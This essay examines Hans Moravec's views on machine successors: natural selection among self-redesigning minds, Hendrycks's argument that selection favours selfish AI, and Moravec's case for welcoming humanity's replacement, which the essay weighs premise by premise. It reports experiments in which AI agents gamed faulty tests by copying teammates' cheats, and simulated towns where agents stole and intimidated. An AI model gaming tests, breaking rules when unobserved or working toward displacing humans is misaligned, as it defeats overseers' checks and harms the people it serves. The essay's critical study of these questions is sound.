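A digital mind that has to pay for its own computing can go bankrupt, but it can also foresee trouble and redesign itself. Moravec gave two answers to whether natural selection would still shape such minds. In *After Life* (1989), he expected culture to leave its Darwinian roots behind once machines designed their own successors. Four years later, in *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter".

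Moravec still had faith in design. Engineers replaced the vacuum tubes in radios with transistors but kept the circuit, and they changed bridges from stone to iron but kept the arch. No animal species could suddenly grow an iron skeleton, but one that engineered its own future might. Design depends on foresight, however, and Moravec thought a mind would always have poor foresight about things more complex than itself. Prototypes reveal only the problems that appear quickly. Some minds would therefore make one enormous mistake, or too many small ones, and perish. The few that happened to choose well would found the next generations.

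Greater intelligence does not remove this difficulty, because a mind's neighbours become more intelligent too. For example, even when a chess program can beat every human, the only way to learn which of two copies of it will win a game is to have them play.

Moravec expected Exes, the machines and former humans living in space outside human law, to rely on rules that had served them well, because they could not calculate the distant effects of their decisions. Each would have a detailed design that it changed often and a constitution that it hardly ever changed. The constitution would determine traits such as aggression, generosity and restlessness. A mind might occasionally amend its constitution slightly, by accident or after long study, or adopt part of another mind's. Constitutions that worked better would slowly become more common. Moravec's two statements are therefore compatible, because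 minds change their designs intentionally while selection acts on the principles behind those designs.

### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known list of conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in the number of offspring. These same conditions made the dandelions in the mown lawn shorter. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that Lewontin's earlier version, from 1970, was too strict because it required success itself to be heritable. Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and that height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer brings any advantage. Similarly, a constitution that helped Exes to claim asteroids early could remain common long after every asteroid had been claimed.

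These conditions allow for designed variants as well as random ones, and Godfrey-Smith does not think the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters to biological theory. He adds that selection may explain less when variation is directed. If engineers simulate a thousand wings and build only the best one, few bad wings reach the market. Selection, Moravec's final arbiter, would likewise have less effect on machine minds the better they could foresee which designs would work. Moravec thought their foresight would be poor, which would leave selection a large role.

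Natural selection is a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and distinguishes paradigm cases from marginal ones. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, apply his scheme to AI. A population is more Darwinian if, among other things, copying is faithful, small changes in design bring small changes in success, and success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of accident.

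Exes do poorly on the last of these if the survivors are just lucky. Suppose a thousand minds each bet on ten coin tosses, and any mind that loses a bet dies. About one will survive, but its successors will be no better at guessing. Selection can improve a population only if good decisions come from something that lasts from one decision to the next, which is why Moravec's account needs the constitution.

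### Minds that rebuild themselves

Moravec expected Exes to propagate more by rebuilding themselves than by reproducing. Lewontin's later list of conditions for evolution by natural selection requires offspring, so it is unclear whether a population of minds that simply persist or perish can evolve that way.

Godfrey-Smith considers a similar case, in which nobody reproduces but one type of individual dies of disease more often than another. The healthier type becomes a larger share of the population through this culling alone. Lewontin's 1970 conditions mention survival as well as reproduction, so differences in survival alone could count as differences in fitness. But if culling were enough for evolution by natural selection, heredity would not be strictly necessary. Godfrey-Smith largely accepts the usual answer, that culling is only part of the process.

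Suppose there are 1,024 Exes with different constitutions, and half of those remaining perish every century. After ten centuries, one is left. It may have the best of the original constitutions, but culling has not produced a better one, and there is no longer a population.

Surviving minds that rebuild themselves can improve between one round of deaths and the next. An earlier version of a mind could then count as the parent of the version that replaces it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, similarly argues that evolution needs only some similarity between successive versions, not reproduction. But if each mind leaves at most one successor, those that die without one are not replaced, and the population still shrinks. Selection can continue only if some minds multiply, as Moravec's large Exes sometimes do by dividing or sending out seed colonies.

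An Ex that spreads over a hundred asteroids could be counted as one individual that has grown or as a hundred individuals produced by reproduction. Botanists have the same problem counting plants. Godfrey-Smith describes groves of quaking aspen in which hundreds of apparent trees grow from one root system, and notes that every Red Delicious apple tree comes from a single tree in Iowa. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued that dandelions that set seed without sex are scattered parts of one long-lived plant, much like a tree without a trunk.

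Selection would still act on a scattered Ex even if it were called one individual, because the parts of an individual can diverge. The branches of an old oak accumulate different mutations over the centuries. In an animal, a mutation that makes a cell divide too freely can cause cancer. Likewise, a distant part of an Ex that kept a little more energy for itself than the other parts did could grow at their expense. Moravec expected many parasites to begin as parts of larger beings.

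Measuring growth over time partly avoids the counting problem. In another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, every individual splits into two, but type A takes one day and type B takes two. Counting offspring per individual shows no difference between the types, yet after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. For Exes, the corresponding measure would be how quickly the amount of computing under a given constitution grows, whether through bigger minds or more of them.

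### How a constitution spreads

Constitutions fit Lewontin's conditions better than the minds that hold them do. They vary, new versions resemble old ones, and a constitution can affect its own chances of spreading by making a mind cautious, greedy or eager to found colonies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that, in Richard Dawkins's terms, an active replicator is something that influences its own chance of being copied, and a vehicle is what carries it, as an animal carries genes. In Moravec's scheme, the constitution is the replicator and the rest of the mind is the vehicle.

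A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose that minds with a new constitution control 0.1 percent of all computing and that their share of the machinery grows continuously at 3 percent a year, while everyone else's grows at 2 percent. If *s* is the new constitution's share after *t* years, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (0.001 / 0.999) × *e*<sup>(0.03 − 0.02)*t*</sup>

The share reaches 1 percent after about 230 years, 10 percent after 470, half after 690, and 99.9 percent after 1,380. Hardly anyone would notice the change in the first two centuries. A constitution that started with one part in a million would need only about twice as long to reach half, but one with an advantage of 0.1 percentage points would need 6,900 years.

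Like Bostrom's pleasure-loving minds, minds with the old constitution can keep growing while their share shrinks, as long as there is free matter. But the formula depends only on the difference between the two rates, so the same shift could happen in a region where total computing stayed fixed, and there the old constitution would lose half its computing. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats reproductive competition, in which one individual's success reduces another's, as a core feature of paradigm natural selection. By that standard, Exes would become more Darwinian as space filled up.

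The result also depends on minds keeping the constitution. If 1 percent of the minds that hold it abandon it every year, its effective growth falls from 3 percent to 2 percent and its share stops rising. Constitutions have to change much more slowly than selection works, which is hard to meet when selection takes centuries and minds may think a thousand times faster than people.

Minds can also adopt constitutions from one another. Boudry and Friederich think that when traits pass freely between unrelated individuals, family lines mix and natural selection explains less. Selection can still continue, though, as it does when bacteria exchange genes for antibiotic resistance and antibiotics favour the bacteria that have them. Among Exes, selection might act on single clauses instead of whole constitutions, much as it acts on single genes.

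Persuasion alone can produce the same curve as selection. Suppose all minds survive and grow at the same rate, but each holder of the new constitution meets others at random and persuades them at a rate of 1 percent a year. The constitution's share again reaches half after about 690 years. An observer who saw only the curve could not tell which process produced it. The process still affects which minds win, and those that persuade well need not have the same values as those that prosper.

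If the first minds have different constitutions and copy them without error or amendment, selection can still favour the best of the existing versions, but no new ones will appear. If every mind also starts with the same constitution, selection cannot change it, because all the minds will still have it even as some fail and others grow. Boudry and Friederich put most computer viruses in a similar category, since they multiply without varying. Computers can compare a copy with the original and reject it if a single bit differs, so exact copying of a common constitution, perhaps enforced by Bostrom's singleton, could stop constitutions from evolving by natural selection.

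The text of an Ex's constitution might stay fixed while its meaning changed. The US Supreme Court allowed segregated railway carriages in 1896 and forbade segregated schools in 1954, although the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection of the laws was worded the same in both years. Exes would keep redesigning the minds with which they read their constitutions. If they developed different readings and taught them to their successors, the readings would vary, be inherited and compete.

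### Whether reputation would favour decency

Moravec was hopeful about which constitutions would win. He expected former companies to keep much of their built-in law and former humans to remain decent, since he saw no reason for anyone to choose to become a psychopath. But a mind could become one without choosing to, through many small amendments that each looked harmless. Selection could also favour a few ruthless minds even if almost nobody wanted to be like them.

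His better argument concerns reputation. People can maintain relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember billions, like a credit bureau. Cheats would find few partners, while trustworthy minds could join profitable exchanges for as long as they lived. Moravec thought reputation would matter enormously among immortals because they would have a very long future to lose.

How much an Ex loses by cheating depends on what else it could do with the money. Suppose a partnership pays an Ex $1 million a year forever, but the Ex could cheat once, take $10 million and never find another partner. If other investments return 5 percent a year, the honest income is worth $20 million today, so honesty pays better. If resources double every year, as they might on an open frontier, the same income is worth only $1 million, and cheating pays ten times as much. Honesty could then compete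 only if the partnership's profits grew about as fast as resources did. Reputation would therefore do least to prevent cheating during the rush for free matter, when minds were deciding who owned the solar system, and more once growth had slowed.

A reputation also has to belong to an identifiable mind, and an Ex that can divide could put the stolen money in one half and leave the bad reputation with the other. Its neighbours might then refuse to trade with newcomers, or ask to inspect a mind's constitution before making an agreement. Inspection would help Moravec's case, because even a mind with no history could then attract business by having a rule against cheating.

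But a mind with a good reputation among its trading partners can still be cruel to others. In the same essay, Moravec expects strong Exes to absorb neighbours that fall behind. Those neighbours have the least to offer as partners, and other Exes that profit from such takeovers have little reason to punish the Exes responsible. The weak would be safer if Exes took cruelty towards anyone as a warning that a mind might also betray its equals, but Moravec does not argue that they would.

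### Hendrycks and the case for selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, draws a much darker conclusion from the same Darwinian premises. He argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions because they will differ, new ones will resemble old ones as developers copy and modify successful designs, and some will spread more than others. Natural selection tends to favour selfishness, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an individual's information at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. For example, male lions kill other males' cubs because this lets them father more of their own, and they don't need malice to do so.

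In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is safe and profitable. Hendrycks therefore expects it to do better on the whole and rivals to copy it. As AI systems take over the design of their successors, many generations could pass in minutes, and people would have less and less influence over what the systems became.

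Hendrycks allows for something like Moravec's reputation effect, in which AI systems could benefit from helping one another and from being known as helpful. He doubts that this would protect people, who would have little to offer in return, and notes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. He doesn't expect kinship to help either, since people are more closely related to cows than to any machine. The same minds could therefore be decent to their partners, like Moravec's immortals, while being selfish toward everyone else, like Hendrycks's machines.

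The example of the two agents leaves out an advantage of having fewer options. A bank would rather lend to someone who cannot run away with the money, so a borrower can gain by making escape impossible. If customers can tell which agent will never break the law, they may pay more for it. Hendrycks's argument is strongest when nobody can see an agent's rules or trace the damage it does back to it.

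In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had no formal model. He wrote that people would at first copy and recommend the AI systems that pleased them, and that most people do not look for ruthless assistants. He added that owners could offer AI systems contracts that reward good work, and stop investing in any that shirked completely. His point about the model is fair. The arithmetic of the two constitutions applies equally to an honest mind and a ruthless one, so the outcome depends on which of them grows at 3 percent. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect ruthlessness to be an advantage, but does not estimate how large the advantage would be after customers, courts and competitors had responded.

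Pleasing people is also an imperfect safeguard, because Hendrycks lists the ability to appear useful among the traits that would spread. Cowen limited his claim to the early days of AI, and it does not apply to Exes, which have no human customers to please.

In a fuller reply, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but say that Hendrycks uses this broad definition to argue that selection will happen and then relies on what blind selection does to wild animals. Domestic animals meet the same conditions, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. The result depends on what the breeder wants. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army might want lethal machines, so domesticated AI could still be dangerous.

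Competition between companies does not necessarily undo this. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, and that the security failures revealed by the Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Passengers value their safety, and a crash is hard to hide. The parallel with AI is weaker when AI harms people who are not customers, or when nobody notices the harm. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than an aircraft and that engineers understand its inner workings less well.

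They see no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without provoking developers to select against it, but farming offers one. Weeders in Asian rice fields pulled up barnyard grass wherever they recognised it, and one variety came to look like young rice. The weeders selected against it deliberately and carefully, but they could remove only the plants they could tell apart from rice. Developers who discard every AI system that fails a test for dishonesty may similarly keep systems whose dishonesty the test does not detect.

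Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could produce dangerous machines if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing. They doubt that superintelligent machines would submit to such a clumsy process when they could plan their own development. This directly challenges Moravec's view that natural selection is the final arbiter, but Boudry and Friederich treat the machines as if they planned together. A dog breeder decides which of many dogs will have puppies, whereas an Ex decides only how to rebuild itself and, however well it does so, does not control how fast its neighbours grow. To direct the evolution of the whole population, Exes would need something like Bostrom's singleton.

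### Cheating that spreads without selection

By late 2026, researchers could observe bad conduct spreading among real AI agents. Vaid (2026) of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The agents had instructions not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. One way to cheat was to write a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it required.

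When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection, because even when an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

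Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

The agents imitated one another, as minds do when persuaded to adopt part of a neighbour's constitution. No agent died, multiplied or passed on an altered design, and the models' internal settings stayed fixed, so the result only looks like a trait sweeping through a population.

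The habit also didn't last the way a constitution is supposed to. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid's experiments therefore show that the habit spreads quickly but is only weakly inherited. They do not test Hendrycks's claim that selfish agents survive better.

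Vaid's results bear more directly on Moravec's hopes for reputation. Moravec expected a long shared memory to expose cheats, but in Vaid's teams it led agents to copy them, because the record presented cheating as successful work. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96 percent to 68 percent. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before any acceptance. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent after the same warning about an accepted one. A reputation system can favour decency only if its records are accurate, and the first record may matter most.

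Selection would occur if a company shut down agents that failed their tests and replaced them with copies of agents that passed. Suppose that one test in a hundred is faulty, and that honest agents fail the faulty tests while cheats pass every test. If cheats start as 0.1 percent of the agents, they become half after about 690 tasks, the same number as in the example of the constitutions, where it counted years. At ten tasks a day, that takes about ten weeks.

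The company could reverse the advantage by keeping agents that reported faulty tests. Such a policy could select between models, and Vaid found a large difference between them. The OpenAI model used in most of the experiments copied cheats readily, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Customers who chose models for their honesty would be selecting an inherited trait, because every copy of a model starts with the same internal settings.

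## The case for accepting machine successors, premise by premise

Moravec predicted that machines would replace humanity, and he approved. His approval needs a different kind of support from his prediction, because evidence about computers, markets and natural selection might show that replacement is likely but can't show that people should welcome it or help bring it about.

His approval also changed more over the years than his forecast did. In *The Endless Frontier*, Moravec offered the consolation that the machines' inheritance of the universe "may not be as bad as it sounds". At the end of *Mind Children*, he openly argued for steering evolution towards minds that see further than human ones. By 1995 he was asking Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

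His reasons, scattered over essays and interviews, come to six premises:

1. Nobody can prevent machines from replacing humanity.
2. A humanity that stands still will eventually die out anyway.
3. The machines descend from humanity through culture.
4. They will carry human memories and values with them.
5. Parents should want their children to surpass them.
6. Anyone who does not want to be left behind can join the machines by uploading.

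Moravec concluded that people should accept their replacement and even welcome it. His claims about prevention and extinction could at most show that resistance is pointless. Whether the outcome would be good depends on his other premises, and above all on what the machines would value.

### Whether anyone could prevent it

Moravec told Platt that people like himself had little influence and were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He said progress is inflicted on people just as natural evolution is. This view rests on his argument that a society that stopped advancing would lose out to its rivals.

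Even if he was right about the boulder, an unavoidable event can still be terrible. Everyone now alive will die, but that doesn't make death good or mean that doctors should stop treating patients. Delaying machine succession would also be worthwhile if it were impossible to prevent, because each year of delay would give eight billion people another year in a world that humans still ran.

Moravec could answer that resisting an unavoidable change wastes effort that people could spend improving it. He did think that designing the machines and their laws would be humanity's most important work. This is sensible advice for people who cannot stop machines from replacing them, but it would be just as sensible if everyone hated that outcome. It also assumes that people can influence what kind of machines they get, and if they can, they may be able to build machines that do not displace them.

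Moravec gave his scenario at least a 50 percent chance, which leaves up to a 50 percent chance of something else. The outcome depends partly on what people believe, since nobody will try to prevent something that everyone considers inevitable.

When Platt asked about people who did not want this progress, Moravec first said that they would get used to it, then that nobody would force it on them. Customers would decide whether to buy a cleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and then to one that claims to be conscious. Each purchase may well be voluntary, but no customer gets to choose whether robots replace humanity. A person who turns down every robot still has to live in the economy that other people's purchases create.

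### Whether standing still is fatal

Moravec wrote in 1978 that if the whole human race gave up progress, the long-term result would be "almost certain extinction". The dangers he mentioned included viruses, asteroids, invaders from the stars, a black hole that swallows the galaxy, and the Sun going nova. The Sun is too small to go nova, but it is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. He reasoned that the biggest disasters are the rarest and that a bigger civilisation can survive bigger disasters, so one that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever.

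The mathematics supports him. If the risk of extinction is *p* in every century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the risk of extinction per century stays constant, humanity's chance of surviving falls towards zero over time, however small the risk is. At 1 percent a century, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000. But if growth halves the risk every century, starting from 1 percent, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 percent.

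Growth lowers the risk in this calculation whether humans or machines do the growing. Humans could continue to develop, spread to other planets and keep their machines as tools. Moravec would reply that people are expensive to keep alive in space, so machines without people would expand faster. They probably would, but a civilisation can survive an asteroid without expanding as fast as possible.

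Replacement would also end humanity. Someone who fears human extinction gains nothing from a plan in which the machines survive and the humans don't, unless the machines count as a continuation of humanity or preserve what made it worth saving. Building the machines could also cause a catastrophe that destroyed people and machines alike. If the chance of that were 10 percent, building them would be about as risky as going ten centuries without them at a 1 percent risk of extinction per century.

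### Children by culture

Moravec thought humans were badly suited to the world they had made. He told Platt that people have Stone Age brains, fitted for villages of up to 200 friends and relatives, but now live among millions of strangers. He said they could change themselves or build "new children who are properly suited for the new conditions".

Adoption is the best evidence that such children need not share their parents' genes. Adoptive parents love children who inherited no genes from them, and Moravec had two stepchildren. Anyone who says a robot cannot be a child because it has no human DNA would have to explain why the lack of shared genes matters so much more for a robot than for an adopted child.

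However, something can inherit a culture without being a child of the people who made it. When a Roman army sacked Corinth in 146 BC, the soldiers killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery, and shipped the art to Rome. For centuries afterwards, the Romans copied Greek sculpture, studied Greek philosophy, and carried both across Europe. An heir can carry on a culture after massacring some of the people who made it, so humans need to know how the machines would treat them as well as where the machines came from.

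By 1999 Moravec was saying that the noblest role he could imagine for humanity was to create artificial descendants that surpassed it as far as possible, according to 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026). He was asking humanity to be as generous as a good parent. Many parents pay for lessons they never had themselves and are proud when a daughter understands mathematics they cannot follow. A father would be a bad parent if he kept a gifted child ignorant to stay ahead of her.

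But children do not normally cause their parents' deaths. Parents grow old and die whatever their children do, and few would be proud of a child who killed them to take their property. 虎嗅网 recounts that Moravec pictured the machines peacefully leaving to seek their fortunes while humanity, their elderly parent, quietly faded away. By the same account, his picture also allowed for an Oedipal ending in which the machines came back from space and destroyed humanity.

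A gentler version of the story avoids this. If every human generation were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would fall to one person after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, without anyone dying early. People who freely chose to have few children, while machines looked after them, would hardly be victims. The comparison with parents would be much stronger if Moravec had predicted this, but he expected the machines from space to arrive on their own schedule.

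The parents in his comparison also sacrifice what is theirs to give up. A mother may give up her own comfort, or even her life, for her child, but not her neighbours' lives. A few companies are building the most capable machines, and the consequences would fall on billions of people who never decided to build them.

### What the machines would remember and what they would want

Moravec might answer that little would be lost. In *The Endless Frontier*, he promised that the machine civilisation "will certainly take along everything we consider important". This included the information in people's minds and genes, which the machines could use to rebuild individual humans or a whole human community if a suitable occasion arose. He also wanted to store other species. Whales and elephants could share their memories with people, while simple organisms might contribute little more than their DNA.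 He thought this far safer than nature's method, which loses genes and ideas whenever the conditions that produced them change.

Moravec made the promise stronger in the draft that Blair published. As cyberspace expands, it memorises everything interesting that it consumes. The creatures it absorbs live on as simulations without noticing the change, and are safer than before because they have become "valued parts of such powerful patrons".

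That promise depends on the word "valued". A machine can remember what people cared about without caring about it. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep samples of the smallpox virus, and scientists have read its whole genome and could probably recreate it if the samples were lost. The virus is therefore well preserved, but people hope it will never be released. Machines could keep equally good records of humanity and have as little wish to bring it back.

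Moravec gave less support for the claim that the machines would share human values. In Platt's paraphrase, machines will develop from their first human programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA, so they should keep many human priorities. The likeness would be rough, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a rough likeness to human values would be nearly worthless.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it have inherited human values in detail. He compares values to a telephone number, since dialing nine of ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90 percent like the friend you meant to call. One of his examples is a mind that has every human value except the dislike of boredom, so it works out which experience is best and repeats it forever. Another mind wants the feelings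 that people have when they fall in love or make a discovery, but it doesn't care whether there is anybody to love or anything to discover. Both minds share most human values, yet the futures they would build seem empty.

Much depends on how values combine. Let *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>10</sub> measure how well a future does on ten things that people care about. If its total worth is the sum

*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *v*<sub>10</sub>

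then machines that ignore one of the ten may lose only a tenth of what was possible. If its worth is the product

*v*<sub>1</sub> × *v*<sub>2</sub> × … × *v*<sub>10</sub>

then a zero anywhere makes the whole thing worthless. Variety and contact with reality do seem to work like factors in a product, because without them other good things lose their point. A taste for music seems more like one item in a sum. A civilisation with no music would have lost something precious but might still be well worth having. Yudkowsky's examples therefore show that some omissions would be disastrous, and leave open how many.

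Robin Hanson replies that human descendants would drift away from present values too. Many people of a thousand years ago would have been appalled by how their descendants worship, marry and govern themselves, and there is no reason to think that the drift will stop now. It is therefore fair to compare the machines with the humans who might otherwise live in the distant future, and those people may be almost as alien to us. If unfamiliar values are enough to make a future worthless, the human future may be worthless too.

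Moravec had already given Hanson some support. In 1978 he considered whether people might keep up with the machines by genetically redesigning each new generation, and dismissed this as "just building robots out of protein". Such descendants would threaten ordinary people as much as any other superior beings would, because being biological guarantees very little by itself about what a creature wants.

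Yudkowsky does want values to change for the better, however, and thinks that humans would have to pass on the standard for "better" as well. The campaign against slavery appealed to sympathy and fairness, which slave-owning societies already recognised in other settings, so people changed their minds for reasons their ancestors could at least have understood. Machines without sympathy or a sense of fairness could change their values just as much without any reason that a human would recognise.

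Human drift has also been limited so far. People a thousand years ago feared pain, loved their children and got bored, much as people do now, because the genes behind these feelings have hardly changed. Hanson's comparison becomes close only if people start to re-engineer those feelings. Until then, a human successor is safer than a machine about which we know only that humans built its ancestors.

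The speed of succession also affects how well values survive. If each human generation keeps 99 percent of its parents' values, about 96 percent survive a century of four generations. If each machine instead designs its successor within a week and passes on 99.9 percent, only a tenth as much is lost at each step, but after the roughly 5,200 weeks in a century, about half of 1 percent is left. To preserve as much as the human generations do, the machines could lose no more than about eight parts in a million each week. Nobody can measure values in percentages, so the figures show only how quickly small losses add up. A computer can copy a file without errors, and the rarely changed constitutions that Moravec imagined would be one way to use that ability, provided the first version was worth keeping.

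### What training on human writing changes

Yudkowsky and Moravec formed their views when most researchers expected people to specify what a machine should want. Companies trained the leading AI systems of 2026 first on an enormous quantity of human writing, then further to behave well. Nobody had to list every human value. Training on millions of novels, letters and arguments gives a system the information that people hate boredom and want their love affairs to be real. These systems inherit human culture more literally than Moravec expected.

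It answers the worry that people might forget to mention something important, but machines could still know what is important and not care. A good con artist understands exactly what his victims value. The agents in Vaid's experiments had instructions not to cheat, but most of them cheated after they saw a teammate get away with it. Moravec's premise depends on whether systems that behave well in training also behave well in situations that nobody prepared them for.

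Good conduct sometimes seems to survive a bad example. In the same experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

The simulated towns of Emergence World are less encouraging. Claude agents committed no crimes in a town of their own, but they began to steal and intimidate in the town they shared with other companies' models. Each town was run only once, so the difference may be partly luck. Still, this kind of failure would matter most to Moravec's premise, because the agents' conduct changed when their surroundings did.

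Moravec's successors would live among other machines, far from any human being, and would redesign themselves many times over, so their values would have to carry over much further than either experiment tested. Moravec was far too confident in saying "certainly", because the evidence supports only a modest version of his premise, in which machines can take on some human values and sometimes apply them in new circumstances.

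### Uploading and the problem of two copies

Moravec also proposed uploading for those who "don't take kindly to being upstaged by our creations". It would give a person every advantage the machines had, "at small personal cost". If it worked, humanity could disappear as a biological species while everyone who wanted to continue did so.

The offer rests on what Moravec called pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, whatever they are made of. In *Mind Children*, he called the rest "mere jelly". Ordinary life lends this view some support, since a body replaces most of its atoms over the years and we still consider the person the same.

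Geraci and Robinson see in Moravec's work a dualism of mind and body, or software and hardware, that follows the structure of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Religious people have long hoped to leave a frail body for a better one. But pattern identity doesn't require a soul, because a pattern always needs something physical to carry it. The idea's resemblance to a religious view also doesn't make it false.

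The harder problem is that a pattern can exist in two places. Suppose a scanner records Anna's brain without harming it, and a machine next door starts to run an exact copy. The copy and the woman on the scanning table then have the same pattern, so pattern identity implies that each of them is Anna. If both are Anna, they are the same person. But one can leave the building while the other stays, so they are two people and cannot both be the one person who lay down to be scanned.

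This is a substantive question, not just a verbal one. If a technician now offered to kill the woman on the table painlessly, arguing that she would live on next door, she would have good reason to object. An upload that destroys the original brain differs only in that the woman on the table is no longer alive to object.

Moravec was quite happy with the idea of duplicating a person. He described a traveller who transmits her mind to a body on a neutron star, where she might think a million times faster. Her original body can sleep until the new memories return, or it can stay awake, in which case there are two versions of her, who may later merge their memories. Until they merged, though, each would have experiences that would be lost if she died, and the other's survival would give her little protection.

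Derek Parfit worked out the best reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He gave up the claim that the copy must be the same person. He argued that people who worry about survival should care whether someone in the future will have their memories, intentions and character, connected to them in the right way. One person can have that relation to two successors at once. On this view, Anna loses nothing important by becoming an upload, even if the upload is not strictly Anna. But Moravec promised that the same person would survive, which Parfit's argument does not establish. Someone who rejects Parfit's reasoning would get only a duplicate from uploading.

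Replacing a brain one layer at a time, as the robot surgeon does, may not avoid the problem, even though there seems to be only one patient throughout. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, asks whether gradual replacement solves anything or just makes the copy easier to accept. Suppose the surgeon keeps every layer of living tissue and then reassembles the brain in its old skull. There are now two people, one who has been conscious throughout and one who has the original brain. Since the slow procedure has produced a duplicate, slowness alone cannot make the machine the patient.

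Uploading also fits awkwardly with Moravec's comparison to parents. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which, by one guest's account, the host told AI researchers that theirs was the last generation that would have to think about having biological children, because people could now upload themselves instead. An uploaded adult is the same adult or a copy, not a child. If everyone uploaded themselves, the parents would never make way for anyone. Moravec avoided this result only because he expected uploaded people to trade away their memories until, as he put it, "the very concept of you will become fuzzy". Those who joined the machines would then fade out too, though more slowly.

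### Whether the successors must be conscious

If machines felt nothing, they could keep perfect records of humanity, act on every human value, and still leave a universe in which nothing was good or bad for anyone. Moravec expected them to be conscious. He told Blair he thought this would happen because a robot that serves people has to predict their feelings, and so needs a model of how feelings work. The robot could use the model to describe another robot that slows down near a staircase as "afraid", and then apply it to its own behaviour and conclude "I was afraid". Moravec believed that such a mixture of models of the self and the world "gives you something very close to human consciousness".

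In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec supported the general possibility of machine minds by claiming that physical law produces everything a brain does and that computers can simulate physical law. Sceptics often accept both claims but reply that a simulated storm leaves the computer dry. Moravec's side can answer that a simulated calculator produces real sums. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like arithmetic, and Moravec's two claims are compatible with either view.

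He also asked Platt how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it said it was and seemed to be. This is a fair challenge to people who are certain that no machine could be conscious, but a failure to disprove something is not evidence for it. Seeming conscious is particularly weak evidence in systems that have learned from human writing, because they have absorbed countless descriptions of fear and joy by people who felt them, and could produce more whether or not they felt anything. The reports of Moravec's robot would be slightly better evidence, because an engineer could check whether the word "afraid" matched an internal signal that made it slow down, although the engineer would still not know whether the signal felt like anything.

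A few philosophers have found value in things that nobody experiences. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore imagined a beautiful world and a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and held that it would be better for the beautiful world to exist. On that view, the theorems and buildings of machines that felt nothing could still have value. But Moore thought unseen beauty had negligible value compared with someone's enjoyment of beauty. Bostrom's fear of a rich society with no conscious members therefore still applies even if Moore is right.

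Consciousness alone would not make the replacement good, since the machines might be miserable. Even if they were blissful, most people would not think that happy aliens had a right to take over the Earth merely because they would enjoy it. Gwern asks whether Moravec would prefer a universe in which humans survive without AI or one in which AI spreads across the galaxy and humans are gone. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible, whoever has it, should choose the second if the machines are happy, but someone who cares about the people who already exist, or about humanity in particular, can reject it even while believing that the machines have feelings.

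Moravec's argument from extinction gives no reason to accept machine successors before studying whether they would be conscious. A mistaken replacement would be permanent, whereas taking a century to study machine consciousness would add very little to the danger from asteroids. Rivalry between the builders might, however, be a reason to decide sooner.

### Moravec in 2026

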